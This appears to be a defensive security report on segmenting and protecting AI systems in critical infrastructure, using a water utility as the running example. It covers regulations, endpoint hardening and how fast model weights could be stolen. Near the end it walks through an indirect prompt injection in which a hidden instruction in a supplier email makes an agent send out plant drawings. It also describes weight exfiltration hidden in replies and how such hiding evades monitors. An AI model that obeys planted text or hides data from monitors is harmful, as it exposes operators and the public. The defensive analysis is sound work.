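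The requirements include physical separation as early as level 2, which supports ASD's low opinion of VLANs around vital systems. However, they describe only what a control system must be able to do, so a plant can buy equipment that supports separate networks and still connect everything to one switch.

For this reason the standard distinguishes three uses of the scale. The target level is what the risk assessment calls for, the capability level is what a product can provide when properly configured, and the achieved level is what the installed system delivers. Engineers can set each one separately for seven groups of requirements: identification and authentication, use control, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and resource availability.

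The standard has no special level for AI. The operator starts with the worst consequence an intruder in the zone could cause, including in neighbouring zones the intruder could reach, and then considers who would attempt it. For example, a zone might contain a server that predicts pump failures from vibration readings. The readings are hardly secret, so level 1 may be enough for confidentiality. Corrupted predictions could let a pump fail, which might justify level 2 for integrity. If the zone also had a connection towards the pump controllers, restricted data flow might need level 3, because the main concern there is an attacker who understands controllers. The operator has to judge these levels, since the standard prescribes the steps of the assessment but not which level a given risk requires.

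Equipment placed in an existing zone has to meet that zone's target. An inference server inside a level 3 control zone would need level 3 protection, which is hard to reach with general-purpose serving software that has unauthenticated management functions. Giving the AI its own zone with a strict conduit is usually easier. Higher targets cost more to reach, so a break-even calculation is worth doing before committing to one.

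Security levels have two weaknesses when applied to AI. They rate resistance to attackers and accidental misuse, so a model in a level 4 zone can still make errors, which belong in the plant's safety analysis. The scale also treats knowledge of industrial control as scarce, but Megas and colleagues expect AI-enabled attacks to make it easier to break into networks. If they are right, attackers with few resources may gain skills that the scale associates with level 3, and an operator who chose level 2 because specialists were rare should reconsider that choice.

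### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The obligations for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

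The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the term "safety component". A system used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control no longer qualifies. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety does qualify, even if its use falls within that list, so an operator can't exempt a pump controller just by calling it an efficiency tool.

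The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples of which AI systems would count as high-risk. An AI pressure sensor for drinking water is high-risk, as is a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. A predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines is not, because it doesn't directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently of it. The plant's design therefore affects the classification, and the same tool would be harder to exempt if the operator had removed those safety systems.

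Some of the Commission's examples are a poor guide to engineering. One describes a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid. The Commission concedes that a malfunction could mislead operators and the market and affect grid stability, but it still leaves the system out of the high-risk category because it sees no direct link to harm. The example also fits awkwardly with the amended law's exception for failures that endanger health and safety. Operators should base the separation of such a system on the consequences of its failure, whatever its legal class.

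Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have cybersecurity appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but the Act doesn't prescribe a network design, even for these systems. Under the amendment, a high-risk system that also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, can satisfy Article 15 by meeting that law's conditions.

The second European law, the NIS2 Directive, applies to organisations whether or not they use AI. It covers medium-sized and large suppliers of drinking water and energy, among many others, and member states had to write it into national law by 17 October 2024. Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage cybersecurity risk, including incident handling, supply-chain security and access control. The article doesn't mention segmentation, but Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which sets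 detailed rules for cloud companies, data centres and certain other digital providers, requires them to divide their systems into networks or zones according to risk. A company that hosts model endpoints for others may therefore have a firmer duty to segment than a water utility that uses them, unless national law sets stricter rules for the utility.

North American electricity has the most explicit rule. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) are mandatory for operators of the high-voltage grid. CIP-005 requires an electronic security perimeter around networked systems of high or medium impact. Operators must limit traffic across the perimeter to identified access points, record a reason for each permission, and block all other traffic by default. Interactive remote access must go through an intermediate system.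 A well-configured firewall can satisfy the perimeter rule, so CIP-005 requires segmentation but not physical separation.

Whether an AI system belongs inside the perimeter depends partly on how quickly its loss or misuse would affect the grid. NERC's definition covers equipment that would have an effect within 15 minutes. A model that plans next month's maintenance falls well outside that definition, but one whose output changes a generator's setting in real time may fall within it. In September 2025 the US energy regulator proposed approving new versions of the standards that accommodate virtual machines, so an operator should check which version applies before placing an inference server on shared hardware.

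The CIP standards don't cover water. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to computers and automated controls, but it doesn't require them to separate anything.

### What the voluntary standards add

AI-specific standards are more detailed, but they are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is the furthest along, as a finished European standard that national standards bodies had to adopt by 30 September 2026. To conform, an organisation must keep an inventory of its AI assets and their connections, and limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function requires.

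ETSI requires separation only for the environments where models are built and tuned. Developers must create dedicated environments for this work and use technical controls to keep them separate, and training data that isn't based on public sources may exist only there. For a running model, ETSI requires access controls and, if the developer offers an API to outsiders, measures such as rate limits to protect against attacks through it. A utility could therefore comply even if its inference server and billing system shared a network.

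NIST is working on two documents, one of which is a set of overlays, or selections from its general catalogue of security controls adapted to a particular use. *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline for predictive AI, uses predictive maintenance as one of its two examples. Its sample table includes boundary protection against the theft of models and data. A longer list of controls that NIST may add includes system partitioning, process isolation and fail-safe procedures.

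The outline assumes that the AI system has a "moderate" impact rating, the middle of three federal ratings. That suits a tool that schedules repairs, but an operator whose model could cause severe harm would need to start from the stricter "high" set of controls. NIST has said it will reconsider the assumption. The overlays are optional, and NIST invites organisations to use whichever suggestions apply to them. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists only a concept paper and this outline. The page's title follows an executive order of September 2026 that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans to finish the series in 2027.

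The other document, the draft by Megas and colleagues, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI and comes closest to a recommendation on separation. It says an organisation should restrict an AI system's network access according to what the system does and how much risk the organisation accepts, and should give agents least privilege. In most applications, the organisation should limit, sandbox or remove an agent's ability to run arbitrary code, or make it subject to approval and monitoring. The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), and its status is listed as "reviewing comments" on NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the renamed project's page.

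| Rule or standard | Who must follow it | Status in December 2026 | Position on separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-005 | Operators of the North American high-voltage grid | In force; revisions proposed | Requires a network perimeter |
| Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 under NIS2 | Cloud, data-centre and certain other digital providers in the EU | In force | Requires segmentation according to risk |
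| NIS2, Article 21 | Medium and large organisations in listed sectors | In force through national laws | Requires proportionate measures without naming segmentation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk infrastructure | Mainly providers of AI safety components, and organisations that use them | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Requires appropriate cybersecurity without prescribing a network design |
| IEC 62443 | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator adopts it | Published | Requires separation that increases with the target level |
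| ETSI baseline | Nobody, on the same terms | Published | Requires it for development and tuning only |
| NIST overlays | Nobody, on the same terms | Outline | Proposes boundary protection and partitioning |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Nobody, on the same terms | Preliminary draft | Recommends limits on network access |

### A water utility classifies four systems

Suppose the water utility has four AI systems and supplies a town in the EU. It answers the five questions for each one:

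| | Public chatbot | Document assistant | Maintenance predictor | Pump-setting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Published web pages | Repair records, contracts, drawings | Copies of sensor readings, repair history | Live pressures, tank levels, demand forecasts |
| Changes | Nothing | Nothing | Opens work orders | Nothing directly; operators enter its proposals |
| Who supplies input | Anyone | Staff, and suppliers through their documents | Sensors and repair crews | Sensors, forecasts and operators' notes |
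| If wrong | A customer gets bad advice | A planner gets bad advice, or records leak | A pump fails early, or crews do needless work | Pressure falls or surges |
| If absent | Customers read the website or call | Staff search by hand | Crews return to fixed schedules | Operators set the pumps themselves |
| Time to reverse | Minutes for the page | Never, for a leak | Days | Seconds for the setting, days for the damage |

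The chatbot gets its own network segment, or an outside provider's endpoint, and no credentials for internal systems. It doesn't meet the high-value criteria. The utility does have to consider contamination alerts, when a false answer could make people ill. During an alert, the website can display the official notice word for word instead of letting the model paraphrase it. The classification would no longer hold if the chatbot gained a feature for checking water bills, because the company's most exposed system could then read customer accounts.

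The document assistant needs segmentation and should retrieve only what the person asking is allowed to see. Repair records are of modest interest to an outsider, but a diagram of the control network or a page of remote-access instructions would help someone plan an attack on the plant. If planners need those files, the assistant is a high-value asset because of its informational value, and the files should go into a separate index that fewer people can search. Otherwise, the utility can leave them out of the index, and ordinary protection for confidential business data is probably enough.

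The maintenance predictor works from copies of plant data, so it can run outside the plant with a one-way feed. It resembles NIST's example, in which the model creates work orders automatically and learns from the repairs that prove necessary. An attacker who can edit the repair history could gradually teach the model to overlook a failing pump. The utility should therefore restrict who can edit those records and cap the number of orders the model can open in a day. Under the Commission's draft examples, the predictor is unlikely to be high-risk as long as alarms and safety cut-outs work without it. That argument is weaker if the utility stops routine inspections because the model seems reliable.

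How much separation the agent needs depends mostly on how its proposals reach the controllers. If an operator reviews each proposal and types it in, and the controllers enforce fixed limits on pressure and rate of change whatever anyone enters, the agent can stay outside the plant with a one-way feed like the predictor's. The limits matter because low pressure can draw polluted groundwater into a leaking pipe, and an abrupt change in pumping can send a surge through the network that bursts a main. If software loads the proposals automatically, the agent is part of the control system and has to meet the control zone's target level. That would be hard to justify for a language model, and government agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks for now.

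The legal classification depends on the same facts. An agent that only saves electricity looks like performance optimisation, which the amended AI Act exempts, but the exemption fails if a malfunction would endanger health. Fixed limits in the controllers make that danger less likely, so they support the case for exemption as well as protecting the pipes. The utility should place less trust in the operator's review until it has checked its records. If the control room has accepted nearly every proposal within a few seconds, the utility should classify the agent as though it set the pumps itself.

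## How is a model endpoint protected as a high-value asset?

If the water utility's planners need the document assistant to retrieve drawings of the control network, the assistant becomes a high-value asset. The model endpoint processes every page the assistant retrieves, so it needs the same protection as the assistant. Suppose the utility runs the model on its own server, behind a gateway.

The guidance that NSA and its partners published in April 2024 is still the best starting document for this case, and later guidance has extended it without replacing it. In May 2025 the agencies built on it with advice on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). Guidance on the AI supply chain followed in March 2026, covering training data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure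 and outside services, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. TechInformed reports that this guidance still refers readers to the 2024 document. The 2024 document has gaps. For example, it tells operators to watch for frequent or repetitive inputs but does not explain how to set a quota.

### Who can reach the endpoint

An organisation needs an inventory of its model endpoints before it adds technical controls, because it can't protect a server it has forgotten. Each entry should list the endpoint's owner, its model and version, its network addresses, the applications allowed to call it and every credential it holds. NSA wants whoever is accountable for the organisation's cybersecurity to be accountable for its AI systems too, so a server set up by the engineering department still falls under the usual rules. If someone regularly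 compares the inventory with a scan of the organisation's own addresses and with its bills from model providers, it can help the organisation find an abandoned test server before an outsider does, though the inventory doesn't block attacks by itself.

A private network address keeps the endpoint off the public internet, so people who scan for open model servers can't connect to it. This prevents most opportunistic theft of computing power. A private address doesn't stop an intruder who already controls an employee's laptop, or server-side request forgery through another company server. It also doesn't stop prompt injection, because the hostile text arrives in a document the assistant is supposed to read.

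Mutual authentication makes the laptop less useful to the intruder. In an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server proves its identity. With mutual TLS, the caller also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. A machine without a certificate gets no reply, even from the same network segment. The assistant can also verify that it has reached the real gateway, not an impostor that collects prompts. However, the certificate identifies only the assistant, not the planner using it. To show planners only the files they are allowed to see, the assistant has to pass on their identity, and the document store has to check it. An attacker who takes over the assistant can also use its certificate.

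Many applications identify themselves with an API key, a string that works for anyone who copies it until someone revokes it. A short-lived credential tied to one workload is almost useless to the kind of key thief Microsoft sued over its Azure service. The platform that starts the assistant confirms its identity to an identity service, which issues a token that names the assistant, works only at this endpoint and expires after, say, 15 minutes. A token leaked in a code repository will have expired by the time a stranger finds it. An attacker who controls the running assistant can keep requesting new tokens, so the identity service also needs a way to deny tokens to a suspect workload.

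### What a caller may spend and send

A limit on the number of requests is the easiest quota to set, but it controls cost poorly. Suppose the assistant may send 60 requests a minute to a paid model that costs $3 per million input tokens. If each request contains 1,000 tokens, running at the limit all day costs about $260. A thief who puts 100,000 tokens in each request can spend almost $26,000 a day under the same limit.

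The gateway therefore has to count tokens and money as well. A token quota alone is not enough if callers can choose their model, because the same number of tokens may cost many times more on the strongest one. Since the length of a reply is unknown in advance, the gateway should reserve the cost of the longest reply that a request permits and release the unused part afterwards. Otherwise, a burst of simultaneous requests can pass the check before the gateway has charged for any of them.

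Quotas limit the damage from a stolen credential and slow down anyone who tries to copy a model through its replies. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) recommends capping replies per credential to defend against such copying. This cap does little against a group with thousands of accounts. Quotas also let an attacker stop the service by using up a shared budget, so each workload should have its own budget, with an alert well before the money runs out.

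Inspecting inputs works best where the rules are exact. The gateway can reject oversized prompts, unknown parameters and image addresses outside a permitted list. The address check blocks the request forgery that worked against LMDeploy. If no application needs log probabilities or adjustments to token scores, the gateway can also refuse requests for them, because the method for extracting a model's last layer depends on those features. The NSA advises that interfaces return only the minimum data a task requires.

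Prompt injection has no exact pattern for a filter to match. A filter can catch familiar wording, but an attacker can rephrase the instruction, translate it or spread it across several documents. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting the most advanced models, calls robust detection of hostile content an open research problem. Filters are still worth running because they stop careless attacks with little effort, but the utility shouldn't treat them as a reason to give the assistant more access.

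Output inspection has a similar limit. A filter can remove apparent passwords and links to outside addresses, which an attacker could use to send data out when a browser loads them. But a model under an attacker's control can encode the same data so that it matches none of the filter's patterns. The filter is also unlikely to catch a well-written answer that recommends the wrong valve.

### Logs the server cannot change

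An intruder who takes over the inference server will want to erase the evidence. The server should therefore write its logs to another system, where it can add entries but not read, change or delete them. The server's administrators should have no rights over that system. NSA recommends immutable backup storage, particularly for logs. RAND calls for hardware-level protection of monitoring logs when the likely attacker is a state.

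Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, an opinion piece by a government contractor, gives a sensible minimum for each log entry: who asked what, which model ran, what data the system retrieved and which filters it applied. At the utility, these records would let an investigator find every planner who received text from a poisoned maintenance manual.

Remote storage preserves the log entries the server wrote before the intrusion, but a compromised server can send false ones from then on. The gateway should keep its own record so the utility can compare it with the server's. If the server has processed far more tokens than the gateway has passed to it, someone is probably reaching the model by another route. Logging won't prevent an attack, and if nobody looks at the alerts, it mainly helps explain the damage afterwards.

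### A separate management plane

Someone who steals a planner's access can ask the assistant questions, but someone who steals an administrator's access could replace the model, change the system prompt for every planner, or read the logs of everyone's questions. Administrative functions should not share an address, a credential or a network route with ordinary requests. If one web interface handles both, the operator should make the administrative addresses reachable only from a management network.

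NSA advises administrators to use multifactor authentication and privileged access workstations, which are computers reserved for administration. A planner's laptop infected by a malicious email attachment then has no route to the management plane. Splitting the administrative work also makes sense. The engineer who loads models doesn't need to read prompts, and neither that engineer nor the person who edits the system prompt should be able to delete logs.

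Loading a model needs the most care, because a model from outside may contain malicious code. NSA advises first inspecting it in a secure development zone and using digital signatures and checksums to confirm its origin and that nobody has altered it. The operator should test the model again after any change and keep the previous version ready so it can be restored quickly. System prompts need similar protection. If a colleague has to approve each change and the system records it, an attacker with one administrator's password can't secretly change the prompt so that the assistant sends planners to a false support number.

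A correct checksum on the model file doesn't prove that the machine is running the model faithfully. In October 2026, Eclypsium, a firmware and hardware security company, described a demonstration with NVIDIA in which compromised AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning. According to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), traditional security controls would not detect the compromise. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* that hacked hardware could make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers. Eclypsium has an interest in the finding because it sells protection against this kind of attack, but NVIDIA's involvement makes the finding harder to dismiss. The management network should therefore include the interfaces that update firmware and control servers remotely, which the team that runs the models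 may not think of as part of the AI system.

### Is the gateway too valuable a target?

Without a gateway, every application must enforce these rules itself. Twenty applications that each use three providers may need 60 stored keys, and a developer who leaves one in a public repository exposes an account that no central team is watching. A gateway reduces the number of copies of each key, applies the same quotas to everyone and gives the security team one place to cut off a caller.

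However, a gateway also gathers every key and prompt in one place. An intruder who might otherwise have to break into twenty applications only has to break into the gateway. LiteLLM's two security failures in 2026 show that this danger is real.

Hardening the gateway addresses part of this objection. The operator can install fixed, tested versions, remove unused features, keep the administrative interface on the management network and let the gateway contact only the providers' addresses. The address restriction would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM release from sending stolen data to a lookalike address, even after it was installed. But the gateway itself could still have an unknown flaw.

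Splitting the credentials limits what an attacker can gain from such a flaw. The utility could run one gateway for the public chatbot and another for the document assistant, with different keys, administrators and spending limits at the provider. Each gateway can fetch its keys from a separate vault when it needs them, so that a copied disk or database contains none. An intruder in a running gateway could still use its keys and read its prompts, but only for the applications that gateway serves.

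The utility also needs a tested way to run without the gateway, because a team with no fallback will hesitate to switch the gateway off during an attack. For the document assistant, it may be enough for staff to search by hand. A more important application could have a direct route to the model with its own sealed credential and a low spending limit. That route bypasses the gateway's inspection, so it should stay closed in normal operation and raise an alarm when someone opens it. The team should practise the switch at least once a year, since an untested credential may have expired.

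With these measures, a gateway is usually safer than storing keys in many separate applications. An organisation with a single AI application gains much less from a gateway and could reasonably use a simple proxy instead.

### How much protection do the weights need?

Keeping the weights secret matters mainly to a company that has trained a valuable model of its own. For that company, stolen weights are worse than stolen access, because the thief can run the copy without quotas, logs or safeguards, and nobody can revoke it.

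RAND defines five security levels (SLs) for model weights, intended for developers of the most advanced models. IEC 62443 also uses the abbreviation SL for its security levels, but the two scales are separate.

| RAND level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, multifactor authentication, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a management system |
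| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, limits on replies per credential |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing, output limits enforced by hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers of security |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and found broad agreement on the first two security levels but almost none on the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore a more reliable guide to protection against ordinary criminals than against intelligence agencies.

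RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues want to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Their draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. It puts the weights in "weight enclaves", small networks that run only signed and approved software and sit inside a larger network with no outside connection. Few operators need this much protection, but several of the components are useful at lower security levels.

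### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption makes a stolen disk or backup useless unless the thief also has the key. The NSA recommends keeping keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that protects keys and performs operations with them. It also warns against making the keys and the encrypted model accessible from the same place. The server must still decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder who controls a running server can find them in memory.

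Confidential computing narrows this gap by keeping data encrypted in memory while the server processes it. The hardware creates a protected virtual machine that the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection extends to AI processors, with encrypted links between the main processor and the GPUs and among the GPUs. Before the weights enter the protected machine, it has to prove what it is through remote attestation:

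1. The main processor measures the software that it loads into the protected machine and signs the result.
2. The GPU starts in its confidential mode and produces a signed report of its own.
3. A key server checks that both signatures lead back to the manufacturers and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
4. If everything matches, the key server releases the decryption key, and the protected machine decrypts the weights inside its own memory.

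A stolen copy of the encrypted model is useless under this arrangement because an unapproved machine never receives the key. Anthropic notes in an account of its design that the key server ultimately determines which environments are trusted. An attacker who can add an entry to the server's approved list doesn't need to break the encryption, so changes to that list should be made through the management plane and require two people.

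According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, confidential computing protects against a curious or compromised host administrator, but not against vulnerable inference code inside the protected machine, applications that log their own prompts, side channels or physical attacks. An attacker who exploits a deserialisation flaw in the inference server would already be inside the protected area. Confidential computing therefore does little about the software failures that have exposed many inference servers, and operators should fix those first.

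Attestation itself has a weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can divert the connection so that the client verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The attack affects products including the system that Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. A valid attestation is therefore good evidence that an approved machine exists, but weaker evidence that the client is talking to it.

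Thiergart and colleagues find further gaps that the strongest attackers could exploit. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the main processor for memory isolation and code checks, so they are exposed if it fails. The experts RAND interviewed still agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, though they considered it unready for production in mid-2024. Operators can now buy it, and it's a good choice for a company whose valuable model runs in someone else's data centre.

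### How long does it take to steal a model?

Model weights have one advantage for a defender, which is that they are enormous. A password leaves a network in an instant, but a large model takes time, and the operator can lengthen that time by limiting the outbound connection. If the weights occupy S bytes and the limit is R bytes per second, the theft takes

T = S / R

If the weights take up 400 GB, a thief can copy them out over a 1 Gbit/s connection (125 million bytes per second) in 3,200 seconds. The last column assumes the thief first compresses them to a sixteenth of their size.

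| Outbound limit | Time for 400 GB | Time after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 53 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 MB/s | 4.6 days | 7 hours |
| 40 kB/s | 116 days | 7 days |

The lowest limit, 40 kB/s, could still serve several hundred people reading replies at once. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so the connection could carry roughly 10,000 tokens a second. The operator of a text service that size could cap the connection without customers noticing, and would then have almost four months to discover the theft.

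Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights. Anthropic says it had to work out how data was leaving its systems as part of the project, which also helped it detect intrusions. Any operator can get that benefit, even one without valuable weights to protect.

#### Compressed weights

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the thief has to take all 400 GB. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) showed that a thief can compress weights much further than an operator would, because the thief can repair the damage later with extra training. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and then retrained it. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

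Their results for a 7-billion-parameter model are less alarming. At 1.52 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though the repair used only a twentieth as much training data. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they measured only the error in the weights, not how well the restored model worked. A careful defender should assume 16-fold compression, which cuts 116 days to about a week, and treat the larger figures as possible but unproven.

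One factor works in the defender's favour. If a device at the boundary checks that everything leaving is a normal reply, the thief has to hide the weights inside replies. Brown and colleagues estimate that hidden data can make up at most about a tenth of the output. With a compression factor k and a usable share f, the formula becomes

T = S / (k × f × R)

With 16-fold compression and a tenth of a 40 kB/s connection, the theft takes 72 days. This assumes the thief can tamper with every reply throughout without anyone noticing.

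#### Images, voice and several exits

The limit also has to be large enough for legitimate traffic. At a million tokens a second, a busy provider needs 4 MB/s for text alone, and 400 GB could leave in 28 hours. Images, voice and video need far more. Brown and colleagues modelled a service with a 3.6 TB model, in which the thief controls 200,000 user accounts and hides data in a tenth of their output. Their assumptions give these times:

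| Daily output per account | Uncompressed | After 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A voice or video service can still protect its language model by generating the media on separate machines. The server with the weights then sends those machines only text, through a connection with a low data limit.

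Capping the main connection doesn't protect the weights if they can be copied out another way. Backups, copies in a second data centre, software monitoring and the management network may each have their own connection. If one backup link runs at 1 Gbit/s without a limit, a thief could again copy the weights in 53 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, because an intruder with administrative access can change a software setting. Under their proposal, transfers above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that the approach works only if the model is much larger than the output it needs to send. An 8 GB specialised model could be copied out in 2.3 days even at 40 kB/s.

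#### Making the exit narrower

An operator can lower the limit by sending replies in fewer bits. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposes placing identical copies of a weaker model inside and outside the protected network. The weaker model predicts each token of the stronger model's reply. If it assigns the actual token probability p, an efficient code can send that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token predicted with 93% probability therefore takes about 0.1 bits, compared with 32 bits for four bytes of plain text.

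Redwood Research considers an average of 0.1 bits per token plausible but optimistic. At 10,000 tokens a second, the replies would need 125 bytes per second, and sending out 400 GB at that rate would take about 100 years. In practice, addresses and other overhead would require a higher limit. In the proposal, the estimated chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent theft by anyone without physical access was 25%, and the chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence was 60%. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) extends the idea with a design in which the most capable model sends only short, bit-limited answers to a weaker model, which writes the full reply.

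Operators can also check a server's outgoing traffic for signs of weight theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every outgoing message match an incoming request, so that malware on the server can't start a transfer. Operators can also recompute replies on a trusted machine and look for tokens that the model was unlikely to choose. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a statistical test that an operator can apply after every reply while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. The test quickly caught attackers who didn't know the random seed that the server used to choose tokens, but some who knew it escaped detection for at least 250 replies while hiding a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

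At 0.03 bits per token and 10,000 tokens a second, leaking a 400 GB model would take more than 300 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a second. Outbound limits in general protect large models better than smaller amounts of data. At 40 kB/s, for example, the utility could lose 2 GB of maintenance records in 14 hours. Techniques and design knowledge are even harder to contain, since a person can pass some of them on in a brief conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out.

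The experts in RAND's 2024 interviews argued heatedly over output limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests both sides can be right, depending on the service. A hardware limit works well for a large model that produces a moderate amount of text, with little harm to legitimate use. For a small model, or one that streams video from the server that holds the weights, the operator has to rely on other controls.

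### What a customer can control at an outside provider

A utility that uses a provider's model still decides who can use its account. Each application should have its own key and spending limit, so that the utility can revoke one key without stopping the other applications. Short-lived tokens from the utility's identity service are better than permanent keys where the provider accepts them.

Some cloud providers also offer private links, which connect the customer's network to the endpoint without crossing the public internet. The customer still has to set the account to reject requests that don't come through the link, because otherwise someone with a stolen key can use the endpoint's public address.

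Retention terms limit how long the provider keeps prompts, but the customer usually has to trust that the provider follows them. According to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), the industrial security company Dragos reported evidence in November 2026 of privacy failures at several inference providers, including for requests marked for zero data retention. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. A customer that uses such a service should therefore name the providers it accepts instead of relying on a zero-retention label.

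Confidential computing can replace some of this trust with technical evidence. In an ordinary hosted service, the company that supplies the machines can read anything in their memory, according to Cohere's *Security Model*. Cohere offers an encrypted service designed to keep the hardware supplier from reading prompts and replies. The customer still depends on the provider's software and on attestation, but fewer people can read the control-network drawings. If the drawings are too sensitive even for this service, the utility should leave them out of the prompts.

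A second supplier protects against an outage, a price rise or the withdrawal of a model. Buying the same model through two clouds helps only with an outage, and perhaps not even then if both clouds depend on the developer's own systems. Switching suppliers gives another company access to the utility's prompts, so the utility should agree retention terms with the second supplier in advance. It should also regularly run its own test questions on both models, since a prompt that works well on one may fail on the other. For the most sensitive documents, stopping the assistant and searching by hand may be a better fallback than switching.

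## How can an AI agent use company systems without exposing them?

Suppose the water utility turns its document assistant into an agent. It still searches repair records, but now also reads suppliers' emails, opens work orders and buys spare parts. The firewall has to allow a connection for each of these jobs. A firewall can check which machine is calling which address, and some can also recognise the type of request. But an order for two pump seals and an order for two thousand come from the same server, go to the same purchasing system and carry the same valid credential. An attacker who can steer the agent's choices doesn't need to break through the firewall, because it already allows the agent's connections.

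The firewall is still useful because it can block the agent from reaching the payroll database and the plant network at all. To detect misuse of a permitted connection, the company needs other controls that check the action, who requested it and where its data came from.

### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the instruction into the chat. It is indirect when the attacker plants the instruction in something the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or a maintenance manual. An indirect attacker needs no account at the company. At the utility, an attack could go like this:

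1. Someone posing as a supplier emails a quotation. Below the prices, in white text on a white background, is a request to attach the latest pump station drawings to any reply.
2. A planner asks the agent to answer this week's quotations.
3. The agent retrieves the email and adds its text to the prompt, alongside the planner's request and the developer's instructions.
4. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark which part came from where and train the model to respect the marks, but nothing guarantees that it will ignore an instruction in the wrong place.
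5. The model's output calls the document search and then the email tool. Both accept the calls because the agent has permission to use them.
6. The drawings leave in an ordinary email from the utility's own mail server.

Security engineers call the agent in this story a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 to describe a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. Users could destroy the file by naming it as the place to save their output.

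An agent can become a confused deputy even without hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the employee has the same permissions. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit log looks normal because every action ran under a trusted identity.

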